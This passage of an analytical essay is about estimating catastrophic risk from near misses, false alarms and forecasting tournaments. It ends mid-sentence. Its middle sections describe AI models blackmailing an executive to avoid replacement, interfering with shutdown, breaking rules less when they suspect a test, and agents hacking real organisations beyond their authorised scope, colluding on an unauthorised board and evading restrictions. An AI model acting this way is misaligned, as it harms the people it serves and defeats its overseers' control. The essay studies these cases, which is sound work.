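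Counting incidents is a poor way to measure danger because a few incidents can account for most of the risk. Two of the 57 events contribute about two-thirds of the total. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables that controlled two reactors, and the analysts put the chance of core damage at 40%. At Rancho Seco in 1978, faulty instruments showed water in a steam generator that was running dry, and the analysts put the chance at 30%. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows a similar concentration from 2015 to 2024, attributing about 65% of the total risk from 74 precursors to two of them.

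A precursor also can't serve as a warning if the people who need it never hear of it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open and let cooling water escape. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls that the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island 18 months later. His crew realised after about 20 minutes that the valve was open, and shut a second valve in the same line. In the NRC analysis, one of the steps from this event to a melt was the operators leaving that second valve open. The operators at Three Mile Island left theirs open for more than two hours. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had written memos urging clearer instructions, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

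Analysts later estimated that the Davis-Besse event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, which gave the crew more time to respond. Even so, the later accident at Three Mile Island suggests that operators in the 1970s were more likely to misread a stuck valve than that estimate implies.

Precursors can be counted reliably, but the probability that one would lead to a full accident comes from a model whose event trees may omit a possible sequence of events. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or the reports contained too little information. Sattison points out that if noteworthy events can't be placed on the event trees, the trees may be inadequate. He also warns against inferring long-term trends from the annual reports, because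 the programme kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

### A false alarm and what to conclude from it

Accidental nuclear war has precursors too. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated an attack, and the system sent the warning across the American nuclear command network. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Radar sites had detected no missiles, and tensions were low enough for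 people to doubt the warning from the start. Computers produced further false alarms in May and June 1980.

For a false alarm to cause a war, officials have to believe it, a president has to order an attack, and the armed forces have to carry it out. The 1979 alarm could show that the danger is real, because a training tape was enough to start this process, or that the safeguards worked, because people found the mistake before anyone did anything irreversible. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, drew both conclusions in 1980. He told Carter that the situation was "very serious", but said in a memo quoted by Time that there was no chance of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, said that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

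The two conclusions concern different parts of the same product:

yearly risk = false alarms per year × chance that an alarm leads to war

A near miss is a reason to raise the estimate of how often such incidents happen and to lower the estimate of how likely each one is to end in catastrophe. Which change matters more depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone might have expected a serious false alarm once in 50 years and given each a 10% chance of leading to war, for a risk of 0.2% a year. After the alarm of 1979 and three incidents in 1980, this person might expect one every five years. If the 10% estimate had carried as much weight as evidence from ten earlier alarms, four more harmless ones would lower it to about 7%. The yearly risk would then be 1.4%, seven times the original estimate.

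A second person might already expect an alarm every five years but have no idea whether the safeguards work, and so put the chance that an alarm leads to war at 50%. Four harmless alarms should reassure this person, even though they should frighten the first. By Laplace's rule, they lower that chance to about 17%, which cuts the yearly risk from 10% to 3.3%.

The alarms alone could not justify Brown's claim of "no chance." Even if each alarm had a 50% chance of starting a war, four in a row would end harmlessly about 6% of the time. Brown's confidence had to come from what he knew about the procedures. The chance of war also depends on the political situation, and the same tape would have been far more dangerous during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

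### How near misses lower people's caution

People tend to judge a near miss more like a success than a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first experiment, students and people who worked for NASA judged a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

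In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, people controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through a dust storm. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but some also read a paragraph about near misses in earlier storms. Those people were more likely to drive through the storm, because the risk felt smaller to them.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous storms are, a rover's survival of three storms is evidence that they are fairly safe. The rover is about 3.4 times as likely to survive all three if each has a 10% chance of destroying it as it is if each has a 40% chance. But people who already know the failure rate have much less reason to change their minds, and the participants had data on it.

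Near misses can make people either more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more cautious when they saw it as one that almost did. A tree that falls beside a house fits both descriptions. Someone who reports an incident should therefore say which safeguards failed and which one held, because "no harm resulted" and "one safeguard was left" can both be true but lead to different decisions.

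### Putting AI models in invented situations

AI researchers can test a model in an invented situation instead of waiting for a near miss. The best-known trial of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, a model managed a fictional company's email and had a harmless business goal. It then read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail him.

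In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. No model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. Telling the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not end it, with Claude Opus 4's rate falling to 37%.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises this whole line of research. Summerfield and Luettgau's team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and takes the danger seriously. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as proof of language.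 The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got food, as in his longest "sentence", a string of 16 signs asking for an orange.

One of their objections is that researchers and journalists rely on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. Such an anecdote doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or whether it was an accident.

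Another objection is that many studies lack a proper control condition. In one study, models told to do badly on a test did badly, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, a model was told to solve as many problems as possible and to allow its own shutdown, and it sometimes delayed the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver just as much after learning that another is better, even though its choice poses no threat to humanity.

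They also object to leading set-ups. The blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal, as Anthropic admits in its supplementary material. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't reveal what he would do at home. So a high rate of blackmail in such a story may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

The objection about controls is weaker against the blackmail study than against some of the others, because Anthropic varied the threat and the conflict, and the blackmail disappeared without them. The objection about leading set-ups is stronger. The trial refutes the claim that a model trained to be helpful would never choose blackmail, but the 96% rate comes from one story. How often a model would blackmail someone in use also depends on how often it meets such a situation, which nobody has measured. At the 96%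 rate, a model would blackmail someone about once in a million tasks if it met such a situation once in a million tasks, and about a thousand times as often if it met one in every thousand.

Later trials answered some of this criticism. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown experiment with instructions that made it clear that the shutdown took priority, and the models complied. In that version, then, the apparent resistance came from unclear instructions. But Palisade Research, which had run the original trials, tested more models and wordings and found that some models still interfered with the shutdown after being explicitly told not to, though how often they did so depended heavily on the wording. Both results support the demand for controls, and the second suggests that confusion isn't the whole explanation.

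A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In one version of the blackmail trial, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because the runs were grouped by what the model said. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found stronger evidence. They trained a model called o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and its rate of covert rule-breaking across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But their experiments also indicated that recognising a test causes a model to break the rules less, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. An invented situation can therefore hide bad behaviour by looking like a test as well as exaggerate it by inviting it, and it is hard to know which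 error is larger.

### When the targets were real

In 2026 several AI agents under test reached real organisations' systems. In the largest known case, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

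Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April and that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute observed similar behaviour in a full simulation, with no real victims. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

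These cases show that AI agents can act beyond the scope that people have authorised, against real targets and in large numbers, and not only in stories that researchers write for a model. METR reported how many agents took part as well as what the most striking ones did, so the evidence is more than the kind of anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues complained about. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so they had instructions to hack something. They exceeded those instructions, which is different from starting to commit crimes while doing office work.

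The incidents are also relevant to the dispute about what training does to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will give an AI drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour. Agents that attack a company to find out how a test is scored fit that prediction well, but they fit a more ordinary explanation about as well, in which developers reward high scores and get systems that pursue them. Neither explanation requires hostility towards people. Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction. The incidents are evidence of two of them, some ability to control outside systems and to act unnoticed for a while, but not of an aim to kill everyone or an ability to survive without humans.

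How far they should raise the probability of a catastrophe depends on what the sceptical view predicted. Take the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, with a prior of 5%, and suppose that incidents like these had an 80% chance of occurring by now if the claim is true. A first kind of sceptic thinks there will be no catastrophe because training makes models stay within their instructions. On that view the incidents were unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 10%. The likelihood ratio is then

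0.8 / 0.1 = 8

and the probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to about 30%. This corresponds to the reading of a near miss on which the danger is real.

A second kind of sceptic expected capable agents to break out of badly prepared tests, and expected people to catch them and correct the fault. On that view the incidents had a chance of perhaps 70%, and the ratio is

0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14

so the probability rises only to about 5.7%. Here the safeguards worked, or at least the ones that matter did. Someone who thinks the two views equally plausible as accounts of a world without catastrophe should average their predictions to get 40%. The ratio is then 2, and the probability rises to about 9.5%.

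A sceptic could easily adopt the second view only after the incidents. Barnett and colleagues can fairly claim part of it, because they had already written that people would be able to notice and correct problems while AI was still too weak to take over. But they had also treated the rarity of bad behaviour in everyday use as evidence for their side, so a large break-in must count at least somewhat against them. Pessimists face a similar check, because someone also chose the 80% figure after the event.

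The second view also predicts that people will notice incidents quickly, and the record on this is poor. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended. Anthropic disclosed its cases more than three months after the earliest test. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but according to the Press Trust of India it had to stop a training run on 20 September, after an agent got around a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. So people did contain the incidents, but they were slow to detect them, and their corrections did not prevent another one. If the calculation included these facts, the evidence would be less favourable to the second sceptic than the ratio of 1.14 suggests.

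Nobody can yet calculate a yearly risk from these incidents the way the NRC does for reactors. AI developers had no general duty to report the incidents when they occurred, and nobody has published a total number of agent runs, which would be the equivalent of reactor-years. No event tree from a break-in to a catastrophe is generally accepted either. In the chain that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the incidents completed the first link, real-world effects, and perhaps a small part of the second, the spread of those effects. The later links, such as failed intervention and failed recovery, would need their own probabilities. A hundred more break-ins would add about 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to one, and about 10 percentage points if the chance were 1 in 1,000.

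The institute's simulation comes closest to giving a proper rate, because it has a known number of runs and compares two models. GPT-6 Astra completed the unrequested attack more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers' corrections were teaching models a general lesson about staying within their instructions, we would expect the rate to fall from one model to the next. But Astra is also a better hacker, so it would complete more of the attacks it starts. The difference could come from a stronger tendency to attack, greater skill, or both. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to measure these separately. Testers could do so here by counting attempted as well as completed attacks, and by repeating the runs with an explicit order to leave all other systems alone.

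## How have earlier warnings and forecasts turned out?

When AI agents break into real companies, people who had warned about AI feel vindicated, and people who doubt them recall older warnings that did not come true. Both groups are treating a track record as evidence, which is reasonable if somebody has counted the failed predictions along with the successful ones, and if the earlier claims were similar enough to the new one.

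### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a European Environment Agency series, is one careful attempt to count false alarms. The series began in 2001 with cases in which governments ignored good warnings. Its editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

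Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few works. A case counted as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had imposed measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

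| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin because the sweetener causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it does not do so in people. The other three false alarms were a feared return of a maize disease in 1971, a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976 and the supposed danger of eating irradiated food.

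Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases, about 5%, and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But a warning entered their sample only because a critic had called it false, so the 5% measures how often those critics were right, not how often warnings are wrong. The sample leaves out false alarms that nobody complained about and most of the sound warnings that nobody disputes, so it's hard to say whether the true rate is higher or lower.

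The number of false alarms also depends on the definition. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the scare doesn't count as false here because no government withdrew the vaccine. It was plainly a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether to believe warnings, rather than whether governments regulate too much. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false, the total would rise to 36 out of 88, or 41%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For example, they list monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators consider it generally safe to eat.

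Their claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings has even less support, because the agency's editors picked the missed warnings as examples, and nobody drew both groups from one list of all warnings.

The swine flu case shows why a false alarm need not be a mistake. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one of them died. Because the virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme because some of the about 40 million people vaccinated had developed a rare nerve disease.

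The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion. If a vaccine could have prevented a repeat, then on money alone it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 2%. Someone who put the chance at 10% would have been right to recommend it, even though they should have expected a 90% chance that no epidemic would come and they would look foolish. A better criticism is that the government's vaccine committee never properly discussed a cheaper option, suggested by one of its members, of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The programme's director, however, thought distribution would then take too long.

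### Four warnings with different endings

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been false, or precautions may have worked. If precautions have a 90% chance of working against a real danger, the absence of a disaster is almost as likely when the danger was real as when it wasn't (a likelihood ratio of about 0.9), so it is little help in telling the two apart. That requires other evidence, and four well-known warnings each provide a different kind.

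In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* compares their warning to the first credible warning about asbestos, in 1898. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16% of the ozone in the long run, but by 1984 it expected only 2 to 4%. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. A year earlier, a sceptic could reasonably have concluded from the Academy's lower estimate that the chemists had exaggerated.

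Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the production of CFCs. The catastrophe that some people feared has not happened, but measurements support the warning. Research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole in 1987 and found the least ozone where there was the most reactive chlorine. After the restrictions, chlorine in the stratosphere began to fall, and the hole has slowly started to recover. Scientists have therefore observed the mechanism, part of the harm, and the effect of the remedy. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that the cuts will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Those totals come from a model of a world in which governments didn't act, so they are much less certain than the chlorine measurements. Despite the evidence, ozone depletion is on the list of 88 alleged false alarms, because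 a book published in 1994 still called it one.

The famine forecasts of the 1960s failed. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock argued that America should stop sending food to India because nothing could save the country. A year later, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

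Better crops helped enormously to avert the disaster Ehrlich forecast, but that doesn't excuse the forecast, because he had said the deaths would come whatever crash programmes people began. His book can't have started the work on those crops either. The agronomist Norman Borlaug had begun breeding the new wheat in Mexico in 1944, and India ordered 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. General fear of famine had certainly motivated some of that work. A conditional warning, that many millions would starve unless harvests grew much faster, would not have been proved wrong and would have been more useful.

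After their 1974 pause, biologists tested whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. Researchers at the American National Institutes of Health put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria hardly ever infected the mice, whereas the virus itself did so easily. The government relaxed its rules from 1979, and the technique spread to thousands of laboratories without any known epidemic. If the safeguards had been preventing a disaster, it should have happened as they were removed. Most of the original fears were therefore probably unfounded, although nobody could have known that in 1974 and the pause did little harm.

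The year-2000 computer fault is the most disputed of the four. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption. An uncorrected hospital computer in Sheffield did miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and it gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The dispute is about how much worse things would have been without the repairs.

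Some countries and many small firms did very little to prepare for the year 2000 computer bug, so their results can be compared with those of places that did more. Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and had few serious problems. Suppose that places like these had an 80% chance of serious failures if the general danger was real, and a 5% chance if it was exaggerated. Then their escape was 0.95 / 0.2, or almost 5, times as likely if the danger was exaggerated as if it was real. The comparison is imperfect, because countries that started late could use software that American companies had already corrected, and many depended less on computers. If their chance of serious failures from a real danger was therefore only 40%, the ratio falls to about 1.6. It is fair to conclude that the repairs prevented a great deal of expensive disruption, that some of the money was wasted,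 and that aeroplanes were never likely to fall from the sky.

### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

Past fears of trains and electricity are poor precedents for the claim that AI could cause extinction, whether or not that claim is true, because people feared smaller harms. Victorian doctors suggested that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 were afraid of overhead wires because the wires were killing people. Yet some people dismiss warnings about AI on the ground that every new technology has frightened somebody. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world".

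A more specific accusation is that people have already raised false alarms about particular AI systems. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI partly withheld for nine months in 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it for spam and disinformation, and did not suggest that it might kill anyone. It is also too early to judge the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 forecast that AI might surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, since that period ends in 2043.

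Proposals for regulation are harder to test than forecasts, because a precaution, like house insurance, can be reasonable even if no disaster follows. In 2023 some organisations wanted strict rules for any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations, because such a model might pose an existential risk if its aims were badly wrong. Meta had already released one model above that level, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The record since then does count against high estimates of the risk. Someone who thought that each such model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe should have expected only a 13% chance of getting through 200 of them safely.

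Some dated predictions about the arrival of powerful AI have clearly failed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought that an "ultraintelligent" machine would more likely than not be built before the year 2000. He also saw that people would have to keep such a machine under control. These failed predictions are a reason to doubt anyone's dates, but we can learn much less from them about what such a machine would do once it existed.

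In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right to ignore him. He shouted whether or not he saw a wolf, so his shouting had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed their estimate of the danger. Their mistake was to treat his unreliability as evidence that there were no wolves. Likewise, if some campaigners exaggerate the danger of every new model, it makes sense to disregard them and judge the risk from other evidence, rather than lower the estimate because they exaggerate.

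### A tournament for experts and forecasters

Forecasts are easier to score than warnings because they come with a probability and a date. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to predict better, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Tetlock helped organise. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The institute reported the main results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It defined a catastrophe as any event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

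| Median estimate by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so on the long-term questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. The idea is that careful people will tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth oneself. This method has done well on some questions that could be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the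 method works only if effort brings people closer to the truth, and effort may not do so where there is little evidence. Participants in any future tournament could also copy the medians published from the first one.

The organisers paid people for changing others' minds and gave them four months to do it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much. We would expect this if the two sides had different models of the future that both fitted the known facts.

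By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had progressed much faster than both groups expected. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

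| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so multiplying the ratios to get about 65 to 1 would count nearly the same surprise four times. The experts were less wrong, but they also gave most of these outcomes a 25% chance or less.

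Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did with green energy, where the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000.

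Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists. The later check removes much of the basis for that advice, at least for these participants.

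Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule of no change will be right about human extinction until extinction happens, so its success does not show that the risk is small. Combining people's forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's, but the median still did not clearly beat the rule that extends the trend.

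The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give distinctly higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate. Skill at predicting things like the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging the risk of extinction. The questions may also have been poorly suited to this purpose, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of them while disagreeing sharply about extinction.

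Some of the questions that close in 2030 could better show which group forecasts more accurately. One asks whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a probability of 9% and the superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups gave that outcome a probability above 90%.

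### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027* with events. It judged that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best systems at that time scored about 75%.

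In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028. The scenario's makers graded it themselves, and an average of very different measures depends on how they are weighted. Still, this is a respectable result for such a specific story. Most participants in the tournament were further off about the direction of events.

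But the events of 2025 tested only the opening of the story. The parts that alarm people come later, when an AI with hidden aims deceives its developers and, in one of the two endings, kills nearly everyone. The grade favors the scenario over predictions that AI would stall, but not over an optimist's prediction of equally fast progress.

### How many questions would expose an exaggeration?

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use their records on other questions to decide which to believe, because no scoring rule penalizes people enough for exaggerating small risks.

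Narayanan and Kapoor's argument uses two imaginary forecasters. Ann always gives the true probability of an event. Bob does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasters are commonly scored by one of two rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take for Ann to have a 95% chance of scoring better than Bob. Their answer is on the order of 100 million (10⁸) with the logarithmic score and a trillion (10¹²) with the Brier score.

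The number is large because Ann's advantage is tiny. Call Bob's floor ε, which is 0.01. The two differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below ε, and even there they differ only slightly. Averaged over all questions, Ann's advantage is

ε²/4 = 0.000025 per question (logarithmic score)

ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033 per question (Brier score)

Luck matters far more than this. The variance of a single score, which measures the luck, is about 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.04 for the Brier score. For Ann to come out ahead 95% of the time, the number of questions has to be about

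N = 2.7 × (variance of the difference between their scores) / (advantage)²

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance.

In the argument, Ann and Bob answer *different* questions. Each then has their own luck, and the variance of the difference is twice that of a single score. This gives about 2 × 10⁹ questions for the logarithmic score and 2 × 10¹² for the Brier score. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, which is why their first figure is lower.)

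In a tournament, however, people usually answer the *same* questions. Ann and Bob then give identical answers 99% of the time and get identical scores, so most of the luck cancels. The variance of the difference falls to about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. Putting these into the formula gives

N ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 110,000 (logarithmic score)

N ≈ 2.7 × 3/ε² ≈ 80,000 (Brier score)

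| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob answer different questions | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| They answer the same questions | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 8 × 10⁴ |

With the same questions, the requirement therefore falls by a factor of about 20,000 for one rule and 20 million for the other. It is still hundreds of times more than the tournament's 172 questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion holds for any tournament held so far.

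Calling the exaggeration "empirically undetectable" goes too far, though. Only about 1,100 of the 110,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't affect the comparison. On those 1,100, Bob's forecasts imply about 11 events, while about 5 will happen. To catch Bob, an organiser could ask only about rare events, and would need roughly a thousand questions. A gross exaggeration would take fewer to catch. By the rule of three, if 300 unrelated events all failed to happen, that would be strong evidence against someone who had given each of them a 1% chance.

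Such a record might not carry over to other subjects. A forecaster could be excellent at judging the chance that a given bank fails or volcano erupts and still have no special insight into AI. Asking more questions doesn't remove the old difficulty of deciding which past cases count.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages people to exaggerate. It gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. They are only partly right, because the rule gives the best expected score to a person who reports the arithmetic mean of the range. The highest figures largely determine that mean, but it is also the right number to use when deciding what to do.

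Their point about who becomes a forecaster is stronger. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to join the forecasting community, and people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. A few results would expose such a bias in election forecasts, but nothing corrects it in forecasts of extinction. The size of the bias is unknown, and researchers who would rather not believe that their own work is dangerous could partly offset it.

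### 241 language models and one answer

Kauk (November 2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a large survey of AI researchers about how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question gives no date and includes disempowerment, so the answers are not comparable with the tournament's figures for 2100.

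| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' near-agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the matter separately, because developers trained the models on much the same text, including the published surveys of experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and more plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by later training.

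A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of a crowd. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as

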